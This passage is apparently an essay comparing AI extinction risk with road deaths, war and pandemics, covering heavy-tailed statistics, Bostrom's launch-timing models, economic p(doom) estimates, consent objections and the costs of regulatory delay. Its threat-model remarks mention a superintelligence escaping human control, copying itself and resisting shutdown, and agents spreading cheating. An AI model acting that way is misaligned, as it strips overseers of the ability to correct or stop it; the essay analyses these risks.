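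People have sounder reasons to treat B differently. It threatens one identifiable group, who may get nothing in return, and if it happened, it would leave no neighbors to rebuild. B is also much harder to judge from experience. After ten years, A will have killed about 500 people, but there is a 90% chance that B will have killed nobody, in which case it would look harmless from its record.

B is a simple case of a heavy tail, a pattern of losses in which rare extreme events account for much of the total. War is a real example. Vasco Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* analyzes estimated annual conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000 as a share of the world's population. The worst 22% of those years account for 76% of the total.

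### Why past averages mislead

Statisticians often describe heavy tails with the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss they count, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) controls how quickly large losses become rare. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is. For example, losses above $2 million are a quarter as common as losses above $1 million if α is 2, and half as common if α is 1.

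Suppose α = 1 and the smallest disasters in a record kill 1,000 people. Disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 are then a tenth as common as those that kill 1,000 to 10,000, but ten times as deadly, so each group adds about 2,300 deaths to the average. So does each further tenfold step. The average would therefore be infinite if deaths had no upper limit. With a limit of 8.2 billion, the world's population, it is about 17,000 per disaster, and about 94% of disasters kill fewer than that. A typical record of 20 disasters would have an average of only about 5,000, less than a third of the true figure.

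The problem is worse when α is below 1, because each larger group of losses adds more to the average than the one before. Slightly above 1, the average exists but is almost impossible to measure. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) calculate in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that when α is about 1.13, it takes about 100 trillion observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve.

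Pandemics may belong in this range. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found that death tolls from outbreaks over the past 2,500 years are extremely heavy-tailed, with an estimated exponent below 1. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) argues instead that a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster, fits the record just as well, and that the record is missing many epidemics, including ten in Spain. It also concedes that risks with a log-normal tail can be enormous. The choice of distribution matters for estimating the worst case, but under either one, a few quiet decades are little evidence about the danger.

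### Ebola and bedsheets

Taleb's best-known use of these ideas is to attack baseline arguments like the one about bathtub falls and terrorism. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), he objects to the claim that worrying about Ebola is foolish because it killed only two Americans in 2016, fewer than died tangled in their bedsheets. He argues that if a newspaper reported the sudden deaths of two billion people, Ebola would be a more likely cause than bedsheets.

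A person with an infectious disease makes others more likely to catch it, whereas a drowning in a swimming pool doesn't make anyone else more likely to drown. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, John Ioannidis and colleagues compared the daily risk to people under 65 in many badly hit places with the risk of driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues answer that even if this comparison held for one person, it would not hold for a society, because infections can multiply in a way that car crashes don't. They call it an example of Hansson's size fallacy.

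Taleb is right that last year's death toll is a poor estimate of the danger from Ebola. The question about two billion deaths identifies which hazard could cause such a disaster, but it doesn't establish how likely the disaster is or how much good a precaution against Ebola would do.

There is no long record of AI disasters to fit a curve to, so the case for expecting a heavy tail depends on mechanisms like those above, such as faults that copies share and bad behavior that agents pick up from each other. In Vaid's networks, cheating nearly tripled in three rounds. Misuse can have a heavy tail as well, since someone who used a model to engineer a contagious disease would be starting the kind of process that Taleb describes. A chatbot that gives bad cooking advice would not start such a process, however many people it talks to.

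### The break-even with road deaths

Extinction is the most extreme loss of all, and it makes the comparison with everyday deaths easy to calculate. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, and the world has about 8.2 billion people. If the chance of extinction from AI is q per year, the expected toll is q × 8.2 billion. It equals the toll on the roads when:

q = 1.2 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00015, or about 1 in 7,000

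Above that level, AI is the larger danger in expectation, even though in most years it would cause no extinction at all.

Over ten years, the break-even probability, at which expected deaths from AI equal road deaths, is about 0.15%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is almost 70 times higher and implies at least 820 million expected deaths in a decade, compared with 12 million on the roads. Anyone who thinks cars are the greater danger must therefore believe that his estimate is too high by a factor of about 70. Many people do believe this, and they may be right, but they need a reason based on what AI can do, because the number of road deaths has no bearing on whether his estimate is accurate.

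The figure of 1 in 7,000 counts only people now alive and treats their deaths as equal. Someone who also cares about generations that would never be born will set the threshold lower. The figure also leaves out disasters that kill a billion people but not everyone, and any lives that AI saves.

Deciding whether to take a precaution requires knowing how much it would change the risk, rather than how large the risk is. If a safety rule cut the annual chance of extinction from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, it would prevent 820,000 expected deaths a year, about two-thirds of annual road deaths worldwide. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the same 10% cut would prevent 82 expected deaths a year.

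One decision would trade road deaths against extinction risk only if the same project affected both. Suppose the only way to get cars that never crash were a research program that added 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance of extinction. The program would prevent 1.2 million deaths a year but add 8.2 million expected deaths. Waymo's record suggests that most of the safety benefit is available without that risk.

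### When nobody is left to learn

Roads have become safer partly because people study crashes. Suppose a hazard kills 1,000 people in its first year, and the lessons from each year reduce the next year's toll by 10%. Over 50 years it kills about 10,000 people, instead of the 50,000 it would have killed without those lessons. A comparison based on first-year deaths would make it look as bad as a hazard that kills 1,000 people every year because nobody learns how to reduce the toll.

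Wiener generally favors rules that regulators revise as they learn, but not for risks that could end all life or civilization. Such events are too rare for regulators to learn from experience, and waiting for one would be too destructive. They also arouse little public sympathy because they are so vast, and people tend to sympathize with individual victims. Wiener's earlier paper, *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), argued that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is this inability to learn, rather than uncertainty.

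Taleb and colleagues put more weight on uncertainty, writing that passengers who doubt the pilot's skill should get off the plane while they still can. Wiener's version is easier to apply sensibly, because almost every new technology is uncertain. Waymo did not know how its cars would respond to every construction zone, but it could find out from seven cars on one night and correct the rest. Nobody could run an equivalent trial of a superintelligence that might kill everyone if it failed.

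Repeated risks raise a related problem, which Taleb illustrates with a casino. If 100 people gamble and the 28th goes broke, the 29th can still play, but one person who gambles every day and goes broke on day 28 cannot continue. An average over many gamblers is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to one who keeps playing. Humanity is in the position of the single gambler. At the break-even rate of 1 in 7,000 a year, the chance of extinction within a century is about 1.4%. Road deaths over the same century would total 120 million, but humanity would survive and could still make roads safer.

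### Can a large enough disaster justify anything?

If a tiny probability of extinction is enough to outweigh ordinary harms, anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a way the world could end. A 1 in 1,000,000 annual chance that a new phone app will destroy humanity amounts to 8,200 expected deaths a year, and no test could show that the chance is lower.

Taleb and colleagues accept that some claims about risk are frivolous, as some lawsuits are. They reserve their strictest precautions for heavy-tailed processes that multiply and threaten a whole system, and think that few risks qualify. The phone app would qualify only if somebody could explain how its harm would grow. For risks that qualify, they recommend early, inexpensive measures. In a pandemic, these include face masks, quarantines for travelers and limits on gatherings where one person can infect many. They regard lockdowns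 as a consequence of failing to take these measures.

The claim that weighing costs against benefits fails whenever ruin is possible goes too far. A government that refused every trade involving a risk of extinction could not choose between two policies that both carried that risk. Wiener also warns that precautions against catastrophe can themselves risk catastrophe.

Some large estimates may also be too high. When options are ranked by estimates, the one that looks best or worst often does so partly because of error, which is called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten dangers each have a true annual probability of 1 in 100,000, and estimates of them can be ten times too high or too low. The danger that gets the most attention will probably have an estimate closer to 1 in 10,000. A blog article, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applies this reasoning to forecasts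 of extinction. If Hubinger's 10% were 50,000 times too high, the expected toll would be about 1,600 deaths a year, far fewer than the number of people killed on the roads.

The curse is a good reason to distrust the most alarming estimate, but dividing that estimate by 50,000 would require evidence that the errors are that large. The curse also applies to the most hopeful forecast of what AI will cure, which was selected in the same way.

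### Extrapolating from wars

Past disasters might provide a more objective estimate, but the result depends enormously on the curve fitted to them. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that among disasters that killed at least 1% of the population, those that killed 10% were about a tenth as common, at roughly one every 500 years. Extending the same pattern to 100% gives an annual chance of extinction of 1 in 5,000, slightly above the break-even with road deaths. The pattern can't really extend that far for dangers that have always existed, because a species facing that annual risk would have practically no chance of lasting 300,000 years, as ours has.

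Grilo gets a far lower number for conflict by looking only at the most violent years:

| Estimate of extinction from conflict | Annual chance |
|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto curve, fitted to the worst tenth of years | 1 in 2,900 |
| Stephen Clare's Pareto curve, fitted to wars since 1816 | 1 in 8,100 |
| Pareto curve, fitted to the 32 worst years | 1 in 110 billion |

The estimates in the table range from negligible to more than twice the break-even rate. Grilo prefers the lowest because the most extreme years should be the best guide to something even more extreme, and because he considers the generalized curve a poor fit. The median estimate across all the curve types he tried was zero. He concludes that only extraordinary evidence could justify a high estimate for a war fought with AI, nuclear or biological weapons.

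Even the deadliest year in Grilo's data killed about 1% of humanity, so estimating the risk of extinction from it means extrapolating to losses a hundred times larger than any on record. For most of the period, no army had a weapon that could kill everyone. Grilo points out that weapons kept improving from 1400 to 2000 without producing a flatter tail. But a superintelligence that escaped human control might make extinction possible, which improvements such as better muskets did not. His figures are a useful check on anyone who infers a high risk of extinction from the history of war, but they are weaker evidence about a danger with no precedent in that history.

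### People fail together too

The opening example was unfair to AI in assuming that the 1,000 people err independently. People read the same textbooks, follow the same fashions and drive on the same icy mornings. If their errors had a correlation of just 0.05, half the copies' figure, their spread would be as wide as the copies' and their average would still be twice as high. If the correlation were 0.1 for both, the people would have a wider spread as well as a higher average.

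People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately by different people could still fail together. Long before language models, trading programs with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value in the Flash Crash of 2010, according to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). That paper recommends testing AI models together as well as one at a time, as financial regulators already do with banks. The same test should apply to the human arrangement an AI system would replace, or the comparison will count shared failures only against the AI system.

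War is the extreme case of correlated human failure, since a few leaders can send millions of people to kill one another. The harm people do therefore has a heavy tail too, and measuring it over a peaceful decade makes human control look safer than it is. This strengthens the argument that people are the real danger, but its supporters can't make their case by comparing war deaths with the number of people AI has killed so far, because we can't learn much from either record about the worst that could happen.

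For driverless taxis, the ordinary comparison still works well. Injuries are frequent enough to count, the size of the fleet limits the damage from a single fault, and the company can switch the cars off and repair them. A regulator needs to add only an estimate of the harm on the worst plausible day. A system that could copy itself and resist shutdown has none of these limits, and a good safety record over its first few years would be weak evidence of safety, as ten quiet years are for Hazard B.

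## The risks of doing without advanced AI

If nobody builds a superintelligence, people will keep dying, and threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics will remain. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom tries to work out how much danger would be worth accepting for a chance to change this.

Bostrom offers his surgery comparison as an alternative to a more common comparison with Russian roulette. He imagines a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live several more months, and whose small daily risk of a fatal heart attack is gradually rising. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day of the operation, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much better life would be afterward, and whether a more skillful surgeon may soon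 be available.

The comparison suits an individual, who is certain to die eventually, better than it suits humanity. Each generation has children before it dies, so the species could last a very long time without any operation. Much of the dispute about the paper is over whether the patient stands for an individual person or for humanity as a whole.

### Now or never

Bostrom's first model allows only an immediate launch or none at all. Let x be the launch risk, here the probability that the launch kills everyone. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate people would live for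 another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any launch risk below about 97%. The general condition is:

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate, so 40 years gives an m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, and 1,400 years gives an m₁ of 1/1,400. The fraction is the value of the life people already expect divided by the value of the life they would have after a success.

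| Remaining years after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, AI adds only 20 years. The highest acceptable risk falls to 33%, because a two-thirds chance of 60 years averages out to the 40 years people already have. Few people would take that gamble for themselves. Bostrom recognizes that most would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. His later models allow for some risk aversion, but the amount he takes from health economics is quite small. If a life of L years is worth L^0.74 instead of L, the 97% limit falls only to about 93%.

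He also acknowledges that the calculation counts only the interests of people now alive, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### A rule for waiting

A patient can wait for a better surgeon, and AI developers can wait for better safety methods. Suppose launch risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate of k a year. Meanwhile, background hazard m, the yearly risk of dying of something else, continues. The chance of surviving to a safe launch at time t is:

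e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. To find the best time, consider waiting slightly longer when launch risk has fallen to p. The extra time lowers launch risk at a rate of k·p. It also brings deaths at a rate of m, but a death during the wait changes the outcome only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is m·(1 − p). Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

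k·p = m·(1 − p), so p = m/(k + m)

Suppose launch risk starts at 30% and falls at a rate k of 20% a year. For a person with a 2.5% yearly risk of death, the best time to launch is when launch risk has fallen to 0.025 ÷ 0.225, or about 11%, which takes about 5 years. For humanity as a whole, the relevant hazard is the background risk of extinction. If that is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is when launch risk has fallen to 0.001 ÷ 0.201, or about 0.5%, which takes about 20 years.

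| Launch | Chance that a person lives to see a safe launch | Chance that humanity survives to one |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 70% | 70% |
| In 5 years | 79% | 89% |
| In 20 years | 60% | 97% |

The AI system is equally dangerous in both columns. The answers differ because someone who dies in year 10 gets nothing from a safe launch in year 20, while humanity gets the full benefit as long as enough people are still alive. The personal hazard in this example is 25 times the extinction hazard, so a person has much more to lose by waiting than humanity does.

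The rule improves on McAleese's comparison of the size of AI risk with the size of other risks, because a large launch risk is a reason to wait only if waiting reduces it. But it has a serious limitation in treating never launching as a failure. A civilization that flourished for 10,000 years without superintelligence would score zero, so the rule can help decide when to launch but not whether to.

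### Bostrom's timetables

Bostrom's own formula also counts the years people live before the launch and the deaths that still occur after it. This makes little difference in the example above, where his formula gives 5.1 years. The table shows some of his results for people now alive, with "now" meaning as soon as possible:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Starts at 95% |
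|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31, but a reader who recalculated the figures found that the formula gives 31.4.)

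The recommended wait is longest when safety research makes slow progress. Fast progress soon makes the danger small enough to launch, and waiting only adds deaths if there is no progress at all. That is why the recommendation in the top row is to launch immediately, even with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. These are the results when launch risk starts at 50%:

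| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Now | 9.4 years |
| Future years count for less, at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | Now | 6.7 years |
| People are also averse to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

He concludes that such changes shift the dates without overturning the basic result. That is fair for the right-hand column but not for the left. If safety research makes no progress, discounting future years at 3% is enough to change the answer from "now" to "never". Launching is still unsafe even after the longer waits. With all the adjustments in the last row and a 10% yearly fall, the risk at launch is still about 21%.

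A bigger problem is the constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year worldwide. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Both rates are compatible with 40 years of remaining life, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. But the lower rate is the right one for judging a short delay, and it means far fewer people would die during the wait. With that rate, the best wait for people now alive rises from 5 years to about 10 in the example with a 30% launch risk, and from 8 months to about 10 years when launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The paper's waits are therefore too short in many cases, even if only existing people count.

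### Hurrying, then pausing

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety researchers will learn fastest once they can study the finished system. Launch risk then falls at 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. In one scenario, where the system is ten years away and launch risk is now 50%, the best pause after the system is ready is 1.3 years.

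If developers could also speed up the work before that point, the best plan in the model would be to finish the system at once, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. On the paper's assumptions, the launch would still have about a 26% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom sums up the general strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

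Nobody has measured how fast researchers could make a finished superintelligence safer, so these rates are guesses. They may also be optimistic, because a system capable enough to be worth studying might already be hard to contain.

Bostrom's model of safety tests is more useful, because it doesn't require anyone to know the launch risk in advance. Developers test the system repeatedly, launching sooner if it passes and continuing to work on it if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average launch risk from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

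### Background risk against launch risk

For humanity as a whole, we should first compare the risk AI would add with the risk it might remove. In *The Economics of p(doom)* ("p(doom)" is a nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction), the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) do this for AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than people. They accept that such an AI might design vaccines or enforce nuclear disarmament, but point out that it could also design pathogens. They also think the extinction risk from AI is probably several orders of magnitude greater than the background risk it might remove.

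One argument rests on estimates of how long humanity could expect to last. With only natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, the estimate is a few hundred thousand years or more. Nuclear and biological weapons shorten it by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. Introducing AI without any guarantee that its goals would stay compatible with human flourishing would probably shorten it to decades.

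The last step is the weakest. If a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise makes humanity safer, the expected lifespan doesn't fall to decades, because there is a 90% chance of surviving for much longer. A figure in decades makes sense only if the AI is very likely to destroy humanity eventually.

A fairer comparison still favors delay. Dividing 300,000 years by 100 gives 3,000 years, or a background risk of about 1 in 3,000 a year. At that rate, background risk would take more than 300 years to reach 10%. Ten years of delay would expose humanity to about 0.3% of extra background risk, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered a 10% launch risk to below about 9.7%. Tripling the background risk would not change the conclusion much, since the delay would then have to lower launch risk to about 9%.

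Bostrom counts the deaths of individuals, so this comparison doesn't refute him. For humanity as a whole, though, background risk is a poor reason to hurry unless safety research has nearly stopped.

### Richer lives and longer lives

In their main calculation, Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner choosing between a world without this kind of AI, where the economy grows by 1.75% a year, and a world with it, where the economy grows by 30% a year unless AI kills everyone at the start. The planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year.

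The answer depends mostly on θ (theta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When θ is above 1, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
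| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which is in line with most estimates of individual behavior, so their main answer is 0.28%, while Bostrom's is 97%. The answers differ so much largely because the planner accepts the risk for more wealth, while Bostrom's patients accept it for longer lives. Someone who is already comfortable gains little from a hundredfold increase in income but might gain a great deal from a thousand more years of life.

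The economist Charles Jones's growth models help connect the two answers. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he argued that safety is a luxury good. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them while another year of life remains valuable, so it can make sense to restrain economic growth or redirect innovation toward saving lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he modeled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly risk of causing extinction.

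For example, suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the yearly risk is 1%, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for another year gains 10% of a year's consumption, while the 1% risk is an expected loss of 6%, so the planner keeps going. But as people get richer, they value a year of life at more years of consumption. When that value reaches ten years of consumption, the planner should switch the AI off.

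If θ is 1, the planner stops after 40 years. People are then 55 times richer, but the planner has accepted a 33% risk of human extinction. If θ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

Jones also found that the planner will accept far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, because lives could then be gained as well as lost. Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would always strengthen the case for taking the risk. The case for accepting a high launch risk therefore depends heavily on AI's medical benefits. Faster growth alone supports it only if people never come close to having enough.

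The figure of 0.28% is also uncertain because it depends on how much people are assumed to consume today. Growiec and Prettner's results fit their formula only if people consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. At that level, they have almost reached the ceiling on well-being, so growth can add almost nothing. If people consumed 50 times the minimum, the same formula would give a maximum acceptable risk of about 9%. That is still far below 97%, but close to the extinction risk that some AI researchers expect.

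A planner who cares a lot about growth may accept a high risk of extinction to get advanced AI and still give up a great deal to reduce that risk. When θ is 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative were to do without the technology, but would also give up 87.5% of the world's consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research.

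### People who don't exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's decision to count only existing people. He finds it very uncharacteristic, because Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He calls the paper's caveat "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom answer objections to a reckless recommendation by saying he was only calculating what one point of view implies. Häggström fears that policymakers will read the recommendations and skip the caveats.

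Bostrom replied to readers who raised similar objections under his post. He wrote that counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, though he would not argue that it is correct or endorse it all things considered. He also thinks it describes how governments behave better than the opposite view does, since they spend far more on present citizens than on people who might be born centuries from now.

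The paper's title does mention the limit to "existing people", but some of its conclusions omit it, including the statement that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. Häggström's complaint has some force against those conclusions.

A reader also pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's existence on a slim chance of immortality. If one had gambled and lost, nobody alive today would have been born. Another reader doubted that most people care much about distant generations, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly about extinction did not rate it as uniquely bad.

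The early launch dates in Bostrom's original results depend on people caring almost nothing about anyone born later. One reader reran his model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moves from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and launch risk falls from about 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every delay in the table of starting risks becomes at least 28 years.

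### Consent

Surgeons need their patients' permission, and Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He argues that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence, but he doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. He also suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this.

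Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that the patient does make the final decision in his example, and that analyzing the tradeoffs can help whoever decides. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are far from ideal, so he thinks the practical question is how various people might nudge them. This is a good defense of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's objection, because a doctor who has calculated that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's consent.

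Hansson's test is stricter than a majority vote because it requires that the risk be justified to each person exposed to it. Bostrom's argument does better on this test than most baseline arguments because it claims that the people exposed to the danger would themselves live longer. Ms Smith would be risking her life for her own benefit, unlike when a foreign company exposed her to a model she could not use. But this justification holds only if she would receive the treatments.

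### Unequal gains

Suppose only one person in ten receives the treatments, and everyone else still has 40 years left. Average remaining life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and a launch risk of up to 77% would be acceptable under the formula. Nine people in ten would face that risk with no gain in life expectancy. The population average doesn't show this, so anyone who uses the surgery comparison needs to explain how the treatments would reach everybody.

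Even if they did, people would disagree about the date. In the example where launch risk starts at 30%, a very old person with a 15% yearly risk of death should want an immediate launch. Someone whose yearly risk stayed at 0.07% would do best to wait about 22 years. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. He also argues that society should launch earlier if it gives extra weight to those who are worst off.

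One argument for a later launch is that people who reach 70 have had a full life, so the young should get priority. Bostrom thinks this idea appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. These patients valued their remaining time highly even in poor health, which is good evidence against dismissing the interests of the old. It doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer. Bostrom expects concern for grandchildren and concern for grandparents to roughly cancel out.

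Bostrom's paper leaves out other inequalities, including the extra profit and power that might go to the country or company that launches superintelligence first. A reader argued that this omits an outcome worse than death, in which a few people control the superintelligence and dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's formula can't include that outcome because it assumes that life after a successful launch is worth living. If life after the launch were worse than death on average, no launch risk would be acceptable, because even a very long life would be worth less than the 40 years people already expect.

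### Would the cures arrive?

In the models, death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom expects medical advances from slightly weaker AI to take time, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. If treatments took ten years to arrive after the launch, the highest acceptable risk in his first result would fall only from 97% to about 96%. Doubt about whether they would arrive at all matters more, but a 10% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years still gives a limit of 77%, the same as if treatments reached one person in ten. A life of 1,400 years is so much longer than the 40 years people can already expect that even a small chance of it outweighs them.

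The assumption that only a superintelligence could provide the cures is easier to dispute. If ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy to 400 years, the limit would fall to 1 − 400/1,400, or about 71%, and people would have time to wait much longer. Bostrom models a case where death rates fall this way as soon as a system is ready to launch. If its launch risk is 80% at that point, the best pause lengthens from about 6 years to 18, or to 34 if people discount the future less.

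Readers complained that the paper gives no probability for such a breakthrough and ignores cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He thinks current methods of cryonic preservation may work, but almost nobody uses them. Treatments for aging would be easier to spread, but progress has been slow, and he hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed it up.

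Using weaker AI to find those treatments would come close to a risk-superior move, provided the research did not hasten a dangerous launch. The treatments would save people who would otherwise die during the wait, and researchers would have more time to reduce the launch risk. The treatments would not protect anyone from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and Bostrom counts those dangers as another reason not to wait too long. But he writes that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, even the interests of those now alive would favor developing AI much more slowly.

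## The risks created by regulating or delaying AI

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would cause more deaths than it prevents. They usually have one of five risks in mind: people get the benefits of AI late or not at all, less careful developers take the lead, power becomes too concentrated, AI capabilities jump suddenly after a pause, or safety measures create false confidence. The size of each risk depends on the rule, so it helps to consider a specific one.

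On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for a federal law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarizes the five rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

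- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test the models and can block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies, much as examiners work inside banks.
- A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
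- An agency blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, faster and faster. It would not stop a hospital or a drug company from using a new model that had passed its tests.

### Late cures

A rule that holds back an AI system also holds back any good the system would do. In *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, Sunstein (1996) lists such lost benefits among the ways safety rules can increase risk, and gives the example of drug screening, which keeps useful medicines from patients along with harmful ones.

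Economists have estimated the harm that regulatory delay causes for drugs. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new medicines. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated how much sooner drugs reached patients as a result, used sales to work out what the extra months were worth, and converted that value into years of life. By their estimate, faster review was worth 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. Drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe caused a loss of about 56,000 life-years, even on extreme assumptions.

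The life-years in the first figure were converted from monetary values rather than counted from death records, so a popular hay fever pill would register as saving life-years even if it prevented no deaths. The result also concerns faster reviews, not less demanding ones, and a careful review can justify a delay. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence about thalidomide, and the drug harmed far fewer children in the United States than in Europe.

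The study's main lesson applies to AI. Delay can kill people whom nobody will ever identify, and regulators may neglect them because the victims of a bad product complain much more loudly. The study's numbers don't apply to AI, because a drug awaiting approval has already been through trials, whereas cures from a future AI model are a forecast and would need trials of their own.

Anyone who claims that delaying AI causes deaths should therefore say which deaths AI would prevent. Suppose a model would lead to treatments that save 400,000 people a year, and a 90-day delay makes all of them arrive 90 days late. The delay would cause 400,000 × 90 ÷ 365, or about 100,000, additional deaths. Amodei's wait would probably cause fewer, because medical researchers could use the model in the meantime and the wait would delay only the benefits of later models.

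### What fills the gap

Sunstein also pointed out that strict rules for nuclear power can push a country toward coal. Germany became a large-scale test of this when its government closed 8 of the country's 17 reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident and scheduled the rest for closure.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, used machine learning and hourly power plant records from between 2010 and 2017 to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The 2019 working paper estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year, and put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The 2022 published version lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion, most of it still from those deaths.

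To prevent as many deaths as they caused, the closures would have had to avert 1,100 expected deaths a year from nuclear accidents and waste. That is equivalent to a 1 in 10 chance every year of an accident that kills 11,000 people, and hardly anyone thinks German reactors were that dangerous. Jarvis and colleagues calculated the deaths from coal smoke rather than counting them, but the link between coal smoke and early death is well established.

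The comparison is a reason to ask what people will use instead of a restricted AI model. If a rule keeps a careful company's model off the market and its customers switch to a worse one, the worse model is the equivalent of coal. If they go back to a search engine or a doctor, the result depends on the task. The German death toll is weak evidence about AI, because the reactors had run for decades and the emissions from coal plants were well known, while nobody has a comparable record for a frontier model or whatever would replace it.

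### Less careful rivals

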